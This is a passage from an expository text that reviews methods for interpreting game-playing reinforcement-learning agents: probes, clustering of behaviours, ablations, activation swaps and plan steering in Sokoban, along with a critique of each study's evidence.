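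Jaderberg and colleagues' For The Win (FTW) agent plays a version of the first-person video game Quake III Arena in which two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. The map changes from game to game. Players can tag opponents to send them back to their own base, and a tagged player drops any flag they are carrying. A dropped flag is "stray" until someone touches it. The agent receives a small image of its view 15 times a second. Its recurrent network has a fast part that updates at every step and a slow part that updates less often.

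The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each one about five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 facts. For each fact, they trained a probe on the agent's recurrent state, using 4.5 million game situations, and tested it on held-out episodes.

They scored the probes by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random moment when the fact is true than to a random moment when it is false. Random guessing gives 50%. For "both flags are stray", the FTW agent's probe scored 91%, compared with 70% for a baseline agent trained by playing against copies of itself.

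This fact is clearly easier to read from the FTW agent, but it is less clear why. The two agents differ in memory, training and skill, any of which could explain the gap. The game also displays the status of the flags on the screen, so a successful probe may be detecting a symbol on the display. Even so, the network had to learn to pick this information out of the image, since nobody trained it to report on the flags.

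Probes that predict future facts need similar care. At 15 frames a second, 20 frames is only 1.3 seconds. Whether the agent will be in the opponent's base that soon depends mostly on its current position and direction, so a probe can predict this even if the network has no plan.

The researchers also probed the agent at different stages of training. Facts about its own base became readable first, then facts about the opponent's base and picking up the flag, and later facts about tagging and the teammate's situation. They ran the same probes on an untrained FTW network. This is the right comparison because even a recurrent network with random weights carries some information about its recent inputs.

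Jaderberg and colleagues then drew a t-SNE map of the recurrent states and coloured it by flag status, type of room and whether the agent was waiting to return to play. Moments with the same combination formed coloured areas, which were much less distinct for the baseline agent. These groups of activations would be named after situations, such as "in the home base while an opponent has our flag". They aren't strategies, because they don't include anything the agent does.

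### When 97% accuracy means little

The researchers also looked for single neurons that track a fact. They recorded 100 episodes, or 450,000 steps, and for each fact found the neuron and threshold that best distinguished when the fact was true from when it was false. They called a neuron distinctly selective if this classifier was more than 97% accurate. The FTW agent had four such neurons and the baseline agent had two. One of the FTW neurons was active when the agent's teammate was carrying the flag.

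The trouble with this rule is that a classifier can be very accurate about a rare fact without detecting it. Suppose a fact is true in 2,000 of 100,000 steps:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Share of true cases found | Share of "yes" answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 98.0% | 0% | none given |
| Finds 90% of true cases, with false alarms in 3% of the other steps | 96.9% | 90% | 38% |

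The 97% rule accepts the useless classifier and rejects the useful one. This can happen with a single neuron and threshold. If the fact is true in 10% of the steps above the threshold and 1% of the steps below it, "no" is the more common answer on both sides. The classifier therefore always answers "no", and the neuron passes although it barely tracks the fact.

The teammate neuron may well be genuine, because a strong player's teammate probably carries the flag quite often. Jaderberg and colleagues also plotted the selective neurons' activations separately for each situation, and a clear gap between two such distributions is good evidence even when the fact is rare. The 97% figure alone is good evidence only if the reader also knows how often the fact is true.

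AUC doesn't have this weakness, since a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50%. But a probe with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. If a fact is true 1% of the time, and a probe finds 90% of the true cases but wrongly flags 10% of the others, more than nine in ten of its alarms are false.

### What "opponent base camping" names

Jaderberg and colleagues found their named strategies by a separate route:

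1. They recorded 1,000 episodes for each kind of agent and divided the play into two-second clips of 30 steps.
2. They described every step by 56 yes-or-no variables from the game engine, such as which room the agent was in, which players it could see and where the flags were.
3. They trained a variational autoencoder, which reduced the 1,680 values in each clip to 128 numbers. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, it encodes each clip as a small cloud of possible positions rather than a single point, which encourages similar clips to end up close together.
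4. They fitted a Gaussian mixture with 32 components to 400,000 clips and treated each component as a behaviour.

The behaviours included following a teammate, defending the home base and "opponent base camping", or waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. The researchers marked some of these behaviours on the map of activations only after this.

"Opponent base camping" is the name of a behaviour, not of a cluster of activations, because none of the four steps uses the network. The researchers also applied the same clusters to human players, whose mix of behaviours was closest to that of the FTW agent after 200,000 training games.

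Camping occupies its own region on the map, but this is weak evidence that the network represents it. The 56 variables include the room and the flag status, and the map is already organised by both, so any behaviour confined to one room and one flag status will land in a limited region. A better test would compare camping with moments when the agent was only passing through the same room with the same flag status. If a probe could distinguish the two before the agent's movements differed, the activations would contain something more specific to camping.

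The word "camping" also implies a purpose. An agent that stands in an empty base might be waiting for the flag, or it might have no better action available. If it is waiting, it should pick up the flag soon after the flag reappears and rarely stand there when the flag is somewhere else.

There is some evidence, independent of the clips, that home base defence has a purpose. Training adjusts how much each game event counts towards the FTW agent's reward, and late in training the penalty for letting the opponents capture a flag doubled. Home base defence became more common over the same period. Many things change during training, so the match could be a coincidence.

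Teammate following became common halfway through training and then mostly disappeared. DeepMind attributes the decline to the agents learning to cooperate in a more complementary way. That is plausible, but the frequencies alone don't show why the behaviour became rarer.

### Behaviour and activations in ForageWorld

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* also analyses both behaviour and activations. Its agent has to survive in a simulated landscape called ForageWorld by finding food and water, sleeping when tired and avoiding predators. The landscape is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, of which the agent sees 9 by 11. The agent's recurrent layer has 512 units.

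The researchers chose some names by watching the agent. Early in training, it stayed near its starting point for long periods, which they call "fishing". After about 20,000 training iterations, it abruptly began to travel much further. They based other names on clusters of its step lengths and turning angles in windows of seven steps. One of these clusters, mid-range movement, often coincides with predators, and the researchers suggest that it is "evasive or scanning" behaviour.

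Evading and scanning are different strategies, and the movement data don't show which name is right. An evading agent should start moving after a predator comes into view and move away from it, while a scanning agent should often start moving before any predator appears.

The study has better evidence that the agent returns to food patches it remembers. The researchers fitted a regression to the agent's choices of which patch to revisit and found that it preferred patches where it had eaten less often, met fewer predators and seen more cows, which are its food. Most of this information is no longer on the screen when the agent chooses, so it has to come from memory. The agent also preferred patches it had visited recently, perhaps partly because these tend to be close. A version of the agent without memory got stuck in small loops.

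To study the recurrent state, the researchers trained linear decoders, probes that predict a number instead of a yes or no. The decoders predicted the agent's position relative to its starting point up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future, more accurately than a baseline that used the average distance travelled. The researchers present this as evidence of memory and planning.

Predicting an agent's future positions from its activations is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because the agent's current position already narrows down where it will be later. An agent at the eastern edge of the grid, for example, can't go any further east. A stricter baseline would be a decoder that receives the agent's true position and recent direction. If the activations still gave better predictions, they would contain information about where the agent is going beyond what its position and recent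 direction provide.

The position signal also comes from how the researchers trained the network. They gave it the extra task of reporting its own position, and when they removed this task, the decoders did no better than chance. This result doesn't fit well with the claim that the agent's planning arises "purely through emergent dynamics". Without the extra task, the agent did worse in large landscapes, but its movement patterns changed little. The same name for its exploration would fit both versions of the agent, even though the decoders could read position from only one.

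### Logical formulas

*A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* searches for descriptions of strategies rather than leaving the analyst to write them. The descriptions are in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. In the paper's StarCraft II task, an army has to destroy an enemy command centre and can first capture other buildings to get reinforcements. One of these buildings, the Starport, provides aircraft that the enemy can't shoot down.

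The researchers recorded 1,000 episodes each from an expert with hand-coded rules, a trained agent and a random player. They described every step by 51 features, such as "the command centre has defenders" or "ground units attack". They then sorted whole episodes into clusters, four for the expert and four for the trained agent, and filled in two templates for each cluster:

- Condition and action: at some point condition C holds, and the agent then performs action A for at least a share r of the next d steps.
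- Action and goal: the agent performs action A for at least a share r of the time until goal G comes true.

Together, the templates specify when a strategy starts, what the agent does and when the strategy ends. Such a strategy is close to an option as Sutton and colleagues define it, except that it has a single type of action instead of a full sub-policy.

A formula's score depends on the share p of the cluster's episodes that satisfy it and the share q of the random player's episodes that do:

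D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A formula counts only if p is at least as high as q. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.1, the score is 0.51. Comparing the agent with a random player removes formulas that hold no matter how anyone plays. The table gives one high-scoring formula for each of the expert's clusters, with rounded shares.

| Episodes in the cluster | Formula in words | Expert | Random player | Score |
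|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path blocked, no Starport | Ground units target the command centre until it is gone | 39% | 1% | 1.34 |
| Cautious play | When there is no Starport, ground units do nothing for 200 steps | 44% | 0% | 1.76 |
| Clear path | When the command centre has no defenders, ground units target it for 60 steps | 78% | 1% | 3.13 |
| Starport captured | Once there are friendly aircraft, they target the command centre for 60 steps | 100% | 0% | 23.03 |

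The highest score, 23.03, is misleading. The random player never satisfied the last formula, and since the score divides by q, the researchers had to replace zero with a tiny number. The score corresponds to a q of 10⁻¹⁰, which is too low to establish from 1,000 episodes. If the random player's true rate were one in 300, the player would still have about a 5% chance of never satisfying the formula in 900 episodes, and the score would be only 5.7.

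Recovering the expert's rules was easier than describing an unknown agent would be. The researchers chose which unit types to include in their features partly by looking at the expert's policy, so the vocabulary already covered what the rules depend on.

The trained agent was harder to describe. It destroyed the command centre in 13% of episodes, compared with 52% for the expert. One of its clusters, with 158 episodes, has a clear strategy of attacking until the army has aircraft, then attacking with the aircraft. The first part of this strategy holds in 99% of these episodes and 3% of the random player's.

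The paper's description of another cluster, in which the agent captures a building and then moves on to the command centre's defenders, seems to be based on only two episodes, not the 205 reported. The formulas listed for this cluster hold in 100% or 50% of its episodes, to the nearest percent, which are rates that two episodes could produce. The formulas listed for a cluster of only two episodes have rates such as 96% and 85%, which two episodes can't produce. The two clusters therefore appear to be swapped in the published table. Printing the number of episodes next to each formula would make this kind of mistake easier to spot.

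### Strategies from actions alone

*Towards Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2023) uses even less information. It studies a scenario from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each unit has its own agent. In this scenario, four tanks fight four identical enemy tanks.

They recorded the tanks' actions in 1,100 episodes and stored them in a memory network that groups similar actions and sequences. They then averaged the actions over short intervals, kept the most significant ones and merged repeats. This reduced a winning episode of 30 steps to eight entries: move west, move south and north, move west, move east, attack enemy 0, attack enemy 3, attack enemy 1, attack enemy 2.

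Wai and colleagues interpret this as strategic positioning followed by a coordinated attack in a specific order. At least three of the four tanks attack the same enemy in every interval of the attack, which supports the claim of coordination. But the record doesn't support "strategic positioning", since nothing in it shows what the tanks gained by moving, and the last move east undoes one of the moves west. The order of attack could be planned, or the tanks could be attacking whichever enemy is closest. An analyst would need the enemies' positions to tell which, and the method leaves them out.

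The researchers suggest that another team could follow the shortened strategy and play about as well as the original agents. Trying this would be a good test of the strategy's fidelity. If the new team won as often when the enemies started in different positions, the eight entries would contain most of what matters.

A follow-up by Wai, Geng and colleagues, *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2024), added a longer scenario in which the tanks pass through eight strategic points on the way to a target. The published example condenses 254 steps into 26 entries. In a user study, participants watched videos of games with and without explanations and rated how far they agreed that the explanations were clear, useful and satisfying. Overall agreement was 86.67% for the simple scenario and 83.33% for the longer one.

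These figures show that people liked the explanations, but not that the explanations were accurate. An entry like "attack enemy 1" is easy to understand, and participants might have rated it just as clear if it had come from a different game. The researchers could check this by giving some participants the explanation for another episode. If the ratings stayed the same, they would not be measuring whether the explanation fits the episode. Zhang and colleagues' ratings of skills in Procgen have a similar limitation.

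### Matching activations to an expert's words

The opposite approach is to start from the activations and test whether an expert's vocabulary fits them. Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues did this for another StarCraft II agent in *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture*, using ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and decision-making.

The agent must reach either a green beacon with a low value or an orange one with a high value. It always clicks on the most valuable beacon present. If the green beacon is directly in the way of the orange one, the agent runs into it and gets the lower reward, whereas an expert would go around it.

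The researchers gave the cognitive model up to ten examples of each situation. Each example contained the activations of a 256-unit layer and the action an expert would take. For each new moment, the model found the example with the closest activations and predicted that the agent would take that example's action.

| Situation | Expert's action | Agent's action | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
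| Green only | Select green | Select green | 99.95% |
| Orange only | Select orange | Select orange | 89.39% |
| Both, path clear | Select orange | Select orange | 49.04% |
| Both, green in the way | Go around green | Select orange | 36.04% |

Overall, the model predicted 70.09% of the agent's actions. When both beacons are present, it often confuses a clear path with a blocked one, which suggests that the layer doesn't clearly separate them. A t-SNE map of the layer supports this, showing three clusters where the expert's vocabulary has four categories. Somers and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't make the expert's inference about the blocked path.

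This way of naming clusters is useful because it can reveal that a name doesn't fit. If the model keeps switching between two of the expert's categories, the analyst has a reason not to use either for the agent.

However, the choice of layer weakens the conclusion. The 256 units help determine the type of action, such as clicking, and the value estimate, but a separate branch chooses where on the screen to click. That branch could contain information about the blocked path that never reaches the recorded layer. This probably doesn't matter, because the agent clicks on the orange beacon whether or not the path is blocked.

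The layer's activations may also differ somewhat between clear and blocked paths. If they were the same, the model should predict "select orange" equally often in both situations, but it did so in 49% of cases with a clear path and 36% with a blocked one. The new memories the model adds as it plays may have contributed to this gap. A probe trained to separate the two situations would test more directly whether the activations differ.

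### Testing a name

Whoever names a cluster usually knows the game, has seen the map and hopes to find a strategy. The following procedure limits the influence of these expectations:

1. Set aside some whole episodes before clustering.
2. Ask several people to name the clusters independently from random clips. Don't tell them which strategies you expect, and include a few fake clusters.
3. Write each name as a plain description of what happens, and keep any suspected purpose separate. "Stays in the opponents' base while their flag is away" is the description, and "to grab the flag when it returns" is the purpose.
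4. Give only the descriptions to a new group of people, and ask them to sort clips from the episodes you set aside.
5. Compare their answers with the clusters that the algorithm assigns to the same clips.

The comparison has to allow for chance. Suppose there are two clusters, one with 70% of the clips, and the sorters use the two names in the same proportions. They would agree with the algorithm on 58% of clips (0.7² + 0.3²) even if they ignored what was in them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

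κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the sorters agree with the algorithm on 70% of clips, κ is (0.70 − 0.58)/0.42, or about 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The name is then only slightly better than guessing, even though 70% agreement sounds convincing.

Sorting tests the description but not the purpose. To test the purpose, the analyst can pause a clip and ask people what the agent will do next. People told that the agent is waiting for the flag should predict its next move better than people told only that it is standing in the base. If they don't, the analyst should drop the purpose from the name.

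Some clusters of activations will fail the sorting test. The name may be poor, or the network may group these moments by something a viewer can't see, such as what happened a minute earlier. The analyst can check for this by training probes for past events. If nothing turns up, it is better to leave the cluster with a number than to force a name on it. Schut and colleagues had a similar difficulty with one of AlphaZero's concepts.

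## Testing whether the clusters reflect what the network computes

People can agree on a cluster's name even if the cluster reflects only the game, or if the network computes something that merely coincides with the named behaviour. Control analyses can show how much of a cluster comes from the game. Predicting the agent's actions in new episodes is a stronger test, and changing the activations to see what the agent does is stronger still.

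### Controls

The easiest control is to repeat the analysis on the raw screens, using the same frames and number of clusters. Suppose tunnel-digging appears in 10% of the frames in a Breakout recording, but in 85% of the frames in one cluster of the trained network's activations. If a cluster of raw screens reaches 80%, the game accounts for nearly all of the result, but if the best one reaches only 30%, the network has made tunnel-digging much easier to pick out.

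An untrained network of the same design is a stricter baseline, because even random weights combine and filter pixels. It should process the screens recorded while the trained agent played, in their original order if the network has memory. If the untrained network played the game itself, it would play badly and reach different situations, so the analyst couldn't tell whether the clusters differed because of the weights or the screens.

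Retraining the agent from a new random seed shows whether the clusters recur. The units of the two networks don't correspond, so the analyst can feed both networks the same frames, cluster each network's activations separately and compare the resulting groupings of frames with the adjusted Rand index.

| In raw screens? | In an untrained network? | In retrained agents? | Likely source of the cluster |
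|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | What the game shows |
| No | Yes | Yes | The network's design, such as how it combines recent frames |
| No | No | Yes | Something that training regularly produces |
| No | No | No | This particular agent, or an accident of the clustering |

A cluster in the last row can still be genuine. One agent may dig its tunnel on the left and another on the right, so a "left tunnel" cluster would appear in only one of them.

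Similarity tables offer another way to compare networks. Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, used them on a simulated rat that learned four tasks, including jumping over gaps and foraging in a maze. They sorted its movements into 50 clusters, averaged each layer's activations over every cluster, and took the dot product of each pair of averages. This gives a 50 × 50 table K that doesn't depend on how the units are numbered. After centring, they compared two tables K and L by:

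CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA stands for centred kernel alignment, and a value of 1 means that the two tables have the same pattern.

The rat runs and turns in several of the tasks, so Merel and colleagues could check whether the same behaviour had similar activations in each. The activations were largely similar in the layers nearest the motor output, but varied more between tasks in the recurrent core, which is further from the output. "Running" is therefore a reasonable name for a pattern in the output layers, but in the core it covers several different patterns, which an analyst who recorded only one task would miss.

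### Predicting actions in unseen episodes

A prediction test is harder to pass than a control because the description has to hold for episodes that were not used to make it. The analyst fits the clusters on some episodes, assigns each moment of a new episode to the nearest cluster centre, and predicts that cluster's most common action. The figures below are invented.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct actions |
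|---|---|
| Most common action overall | 35% |
| Cluster of raw screens | 61% |
| Agent's previous action | 74% |
| Cluster of activations | 78% |

The clusters of activations beat the clusters of screens by 17 points at predicting the agent's actions. But always guessing that the agent will repeat its last action does almost as well as the activation clusters, because agents often hold one action for many frames. Scoring only the moments when the action changes removes this advantage, since that guess is then always wrong.

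Clusters of activations in the last hidden layer should predict the next action fairly well even if the agent has no strategy, so predicting later events is a better test. For a cluster labelled "refuelling", predicting whether the submarine will be at the surface in 50 steps is closer to what the label means.

In a network without memory, a good enough model could predict the agent's actions from the current observation as well as any cluster label could. In a recurrent network, if adding the cluster label improves a strong model that already has the current observation, something in the recurrent state probably affects what the agent does. This may not be the property the label names. For example, a "refuelling" label could improve predictions because refuelling tends to come late in an episode and the recurrent state encodes elapsed time.

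### Ablation

An ablation switches off part of a network, usually by holding the chosen activations at zero while the agent plays. If a group of units matters especially for refuelling, switching it off should disrupt refuelling more than shooting.

In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) ablated policy networks for three control tasks: swinging up and balancing a pole that hangs from a cart, swinging up a pendulum without a cart, and only balancing a pole on a cart. Each network had 400 units in its first hidden layer and 300 in its second. The researchers switched off a block of neighbouring units, ran an episode, then moved the block along by ten units and repeated the test. They used blocks ranging from 5% to 90% of a layer.

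| Task | Ablations in the first layer | Ablations in the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pole on a cart | Score falls steadily as the block grows | Score falls sharply even with small blocks |
| Swing up a pendulum | Score falls steadily as the block grows | Little effect up to a third of the units |
| Balance a pole on a cart | Little effect up to half of the units | Score falls sharply even with small blocks |

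Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up the pole and the second how to control the cart. Their results fit this interpretation, but they come from comparing separate networks, one for each task, and another training run might divide these functions between the layers differently. They acknowledge that the generality of their results is "strongly limited". A more direct test would use only the first agent and ablate its first layer once the pole is upright. If that layer is needed only for the swing-up, the agent should keep balancing the pole.

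Some ablations had no effect, and a few improved the score. An ablation that has no effect doesn't prove that the units are unused, because other units may carry the same information. An analyst also can't reliably tell which units matter from how they respond. In image classifiers, *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) found that neither the size nor the selectivity of a unit's activity fully accounts for its importance.

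The researchers also used UMAP to map the activations of the intact and damaged networks. When the intact agent swung up and balanced the pole on the cart, its activations followed a path with separate sections for swinging up, steadying and balancing. During balancing, the activations switched between two paths, one for each direction of the cart. In damaged networks that failed, the activations left these paths. Meyes and colleagues conclude that the link between stages of behaviour and activations is essential for solving the task.

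The maps don't establish this. Once the pole falls, the network receives different observations, so its activations will change regardless of what caused the fall. Zeroing part of a layer also changes that layer's activation vector directly. Feeding the damaged network the intact agent's observations, and leaving the ablated units out of the map, would remove both problems.

The paper also suggests that the same state may produce different activations depending on when it occurs. This can't be right for the network it describes, which has no memory and so always produces the same activations for the same observation. The two paths must reflect differences in the observations, such as which way the pole is moving.

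### The swap test

An ablation removes something, so the clearest result it can give is a failure. Swapping in activations from another cluster allows a more specific prediction: the agent should start doing what that cluster's name describes. For a recurrent agent, the procedure is:

1. Choose two clusters, A and B, whose names predict different behaviour in similar situations.
2. Pick moments from unseen episodes when the agent is in cluster A, and save the game at each one.
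3. Replace the recurrent state with one recorded in cluster B during another episode. Leave the game as it is.
4. Let the agent play on, and record whether the behaviour named by B follows within a fixed number of steps.
5. Return to the same saved games and repeat the trial with no change, and again with a random change of equal size.

If h_A is the original recurrent state and h_B is its replacement in the swap, the random change replaces h_A with h_A + ‖h_B − h_A‖u, where u is a random unit vector, so it moves the state the same distance as the swap.

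Suppose a recurrent agent plays Seaquest and has one cluster called "hunting" and another called "refuelling". The analyst saves 200 hunting moments, each from a different episode, and counts how often the submarine surfaces within 60 steps. These rates are invented:

| Change to the recurrent state | Submarine surfaces |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Random change of equal size | 17% |
| State from another hunting moment | 14% |
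| State from a refuelling moment | 68% |

The swap makes surfacing 51 percentage points more common than the random change does, with a standard error of about 4 points. If the random change had led to surfacing 65% of the time, that would suggest the submarine surfaces whenever something disrupts its memory. If the swap had led to surfacing only 15% of the time, the recurrent state might not matter for surfacing, or the next few screens might have overwritten it.

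A random change is a weak control. In a layer with 512 units, a random direction typically lines up with any one chosen direction by only about 1/√512, or 4%, so if the behaviour depends on a single direction, the random change barely moves the state along it. The state from another hunting moment is a better check on whether memory from any other moment would have the same effect. A state from a third cluster, such as "chasing a diver", should make the agent chase divers rather than surface.

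Even the result in the table doesn't establish that "refuelling" is the right name for the cluster. Refuelling moments usually come with low oxygen, so the swapped state may carry a memory of low oxygen, and that memory may make the agent surface. To check this, the analyst can match the two sets of moments by oxygen level. If the effect disappears, "low oxygen" is the better name.

The test is also trivial in the last hidden layer, because the scores depend only on that layer's activations. In the toy paddle network, swapping in the activations for the ball on the left must therefore make the paddle go left. With a recurrent state, the outcome isn't guaranteed, because the agent continues to receive observations from the original scene.

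### Routes in a recurrent state

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined a correlation analysis with an intervention close to the swap test. The agents solved mazes and Procgen games, playing several episodes on the same level and keeping their recurrent state between episodes. The maze agents saw only the 3 × 3 squares around them on a 10 × 10 grid, so they had to remember the layout. After a few episodes, an agent typically repeated a single route, and its recurrent state settled into a limit cycle.

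Repeated observations alone could produce a loop like this. To check, the researchers took the observations from one loop and fed them repeatedly to a network starting from 100,000 random recurrent states. Many of the states settled into closed loops, but most of those loops would have produced the wrong actions, so they couldn't have continued in real play. The researchers kept only the loops that output the same actions that had led to the original observations.

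They then asked whether similar routes have similar loops. They turned each route into a grid of numbers that are highest on the route and fall with distance from it, and summarised each loop by its average recurrent state. To compare the two, they used canonical correlation analysis. It looks for a weighted sum of activations and a weighted sum of grid values that are as strongly correlated as possible:

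ρ = uᵀΣ_XY v / √(uᵀΣ_XX u × vᵀΣ_YY v)

The vector u contains the weights for the activations, and v contains those for the grid. Σ_XX and Σ_YY are the covariance matrices of the activations and of the grid values, and Σ_XY contains the covariances between the two. After finding the best pair of sums, the method then finds another pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. One pair might match a direction in activation space with how far the route extends to the right. With too few samples, the method can find strong correlations in pure noise, but Li and colleagues used 20,000 loops for each setting.

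The first ten correlations were all above 0.7 for both games analysed and for different network designs and training methods. The researchers separately compared the distances between pairs of routes with the distances between the corresponding loops, and found correlations from 0.75 to 0.95 in three settings.

As a control, the researchers used a random network forced to output the same actions. Its correlations fell sharply after the first three dimensions, so matching actions alone can't explain the result. But they drew a new random state for every step and adjusted it until the output weights produced the correct action, so the states contained no memory and no response to the observations. The control therefore can't rule out that some of the alignment comes from the observations, which depend on the route and which an untrained recurrent network would also receive.

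Running an untrained network on the recorded observations would address this. However, in Li and colleagues' stability tests, small differences between recurrent states grew in untrained networks and shrank in trained ones, so an untrained network could score badly just because it amplifies such differences. Scaling down its random weights until small differences shrink would make the comparison fairer.

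The researchers intervened on one maze agent. At the start of an episode, they gave it the recurrent state from a loop in which it had already settled on the best route. In other trials, they first randomised either the state's dimensions most strongly correlated with the route or all its other dimensions.

| Recurrent state at the start | Most common time to settle on the best route |
|---|---|
| Empty | About 250 steps |
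| Complete state from the settled loop | About 50 steps |
| Route-aligned dimensions kept, others randomised | About 50 steps |
| Route-aligned dimensions randomised, others kept | About 250 steps |

The aligned dimensions therefore hold what the agent needs to skip its search, and the other dimensions add little. The agent in the last row explored about as well as usual, so it seems to have lost only its knowledge of the route. A broken network should do worse than one that starts with an empty memory.

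The experiment transplants the correct route, which shows that these dimensions contain useful information about the maze but doesn't test all of the paper's conclusions. A full swap would transplant the state for a different, longer route through the same maze, to test whether the agent takes it. Transplanting a state halfway between two loops would also test whether the layout of the loops matters, because if it does, the agent should take an intermediate route.

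### Testing a plan in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues tested the more ambitious claim that an agent represents a plan. They used probes to predict a Sokoban agent's future moves from its activations, and found that adding the probe vectors to those activations made the agent take longer routes.

Besides the probe for box pushes, they trained one to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square. Each probe had five possible outputs, the four directions and "never", and read only the 32 activations for its square, so it had 160 weights. Including the neighbouring squares considerably improved the baseline probes that read the raw board, but barely improved the probes that read activations, because the network had already brought the relevant information to each square.

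The best evidence that the plan comes from the network and not from the board is an experiment in which the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of an episode, giving the network 15 extra rounds of computation. During this time, the probes' predictions of the agent's later moves improved. The board didn't change, so the improvement must have come from the network's processing.

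To change the plan, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route at every step, and a vector pointing towards the long route where the routes separate. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The 200 test levels of each type were rotated and mirrored versions of 25 hand-made ones, so the success rates are based on fewer than 200 independent layouts.

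The random vectors used as a control also varied widely in how often they worked. When the researchers rerouted the agent through the last layer, five random vectors succeeded in 28% of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so at least one must have worked in more than half of the levels. Perhaps almost any persistent disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Rerouting a box through the same layer gives a cleaner comparison, because random vectors rarely worked for boxes.

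The change in the decoded plan is the best evidence that the "never" vector alters a plan, rather than acting like a wall that the agent avoids without planning. In the published examples, the probes show a new connected route after the intervention, including on squares where the researchers added nothing. Counting how often this happens across all the levels, before the agent reaches the fork, would make the evidence much stronger. The researchers also steered the agent towards solutions in levels it normally fails, and report that the results support their account. Such improvements would be hard to explain as damage caused by the intervention.

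This is stronger evidence for an internal plan than any map of clusters. The researchers could obtain it because Sokoban has a small board and they could guess in advance which facts a plan would contain. It is less obvious which facts to probe for when the strategy is "defending the home base".

### States the network never visits

Interventions can push a network into states that never occur in play, and its behaviour in those states may reveal little about how it normally works. In the toy paddle network, for example, setting h₁ to zero for the first ball changes the activation vector to (0, 0.2) and makes the paddle go left. But no ball position can produce that vector, because h₂ is always at least 0.3 when h₁ is zero.

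The conclusion still holds here. The nearest vector that can occur with h₁ at zero is (0, 0.3), which gives scores of 0.6 for left and 0.3 for right, so the paddle still goes left. In a real network, the analyst can measure the distance from the altered state to the closest recorded one and compare it with the usual distance between recorded states from different episodes. If the first distance is ten times the second, the result is weak evidence.

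Swapping in a recorded state reduces the problem because that state did occur, but its combination with the current screen may still be new. For example, a "refuelling" memory might never have coincided with a full oxygen bar. The analyst can swap states only between moments with similar screens, although this leaves fewer cases and rules out the most striking ones.

A network in an unfamiliar state would probably fail, freeze or move erratically, and is unlikely to solve a Sokoban level by the one route the researchers chose. The objection is therefore much stronger against ablation studies, where the main result is a lower score, than against swaps that produce competent and specific behaviour.

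But competent behaviour shows only that the activations can cause it, because the intervention might activate a pathway that the network never uses in ordinary play. The analyst can check this by comparing moments in unaltered episodes when the screen and oxygen level are roughly the same. If the submarine surfaces more often when its recurrent state is closer to the refuelling cluster, the same relationship holds in normal play. Together with a successful swap, this would be good evidence that the agent uses the property.

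An intervention can also fail because the network recovers. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the recurrent state, most agents soon returned to their usual loop. Recovery often took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, where the player must keep reacting to moving enemies or fish. So if a swap has no lasting effect, new observations may simply have corrected it. Repeating the change at every step, as in Sokoban, helps prevent this, but it also keeps the network in an unusual state for longer.

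### Trying the methods on a known machine

Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, so it is hard to tell whether these methods give the right answer. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) tested standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely. Jonas and Kording simulated the 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a processor almost identical to the one in the Atari console, as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

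They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needs while starting up and another doesn't, so an analyst would be wrong to conclude that one of them is specific to Donkey Kong.

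Correlations were misleading too. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. The researchers also reduced the whole chip's activity during Space Invaders to six dimensions and compared these with 25 known signals. Two dimensions matched the processor's clock signals, and another matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These variables are real and important, but Jonas and Kording point out that finding them explains very little about how the chip processes information. A map of activations that separates neatly by oxygen level could explain just as little about how the network does.

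Merel and colleagues reply that the apparent failure is "partly a misdirection", because neuroscientists developed these methods for brains and the kinds of processing they expect to find there. Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is not a processor, and that their narrow set of behaviours limited what the methods could find. A trained game-playing agent also differs from the 6502 in having no separate program. The 6502 can run any game, and the program on the cartridge makes Donkey Kong different from Pitfall, whereas whatever an agent has learned about its game is in its weights. Looking for strategies in the weights is therefore more reasonable than looking for Donkey Kong in the transistors. Jonas and Kording's warning still applies to single ablations and correlations, since neither shows what operation a component performs.

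The chip simulation was too slow to play the games for long, and it didn't suit methods that use gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the whole Atari console to remove these limits. They wrote two versions in different programming languages, and both matched the reference emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel in tests on 64 games.

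A console works in whole numbers and yes-or-no decisions, so most of its gradients are zero or undefined. The researchers therefore pair each exact value with a smooth approximation:

output = soft + sg(hard − soft)

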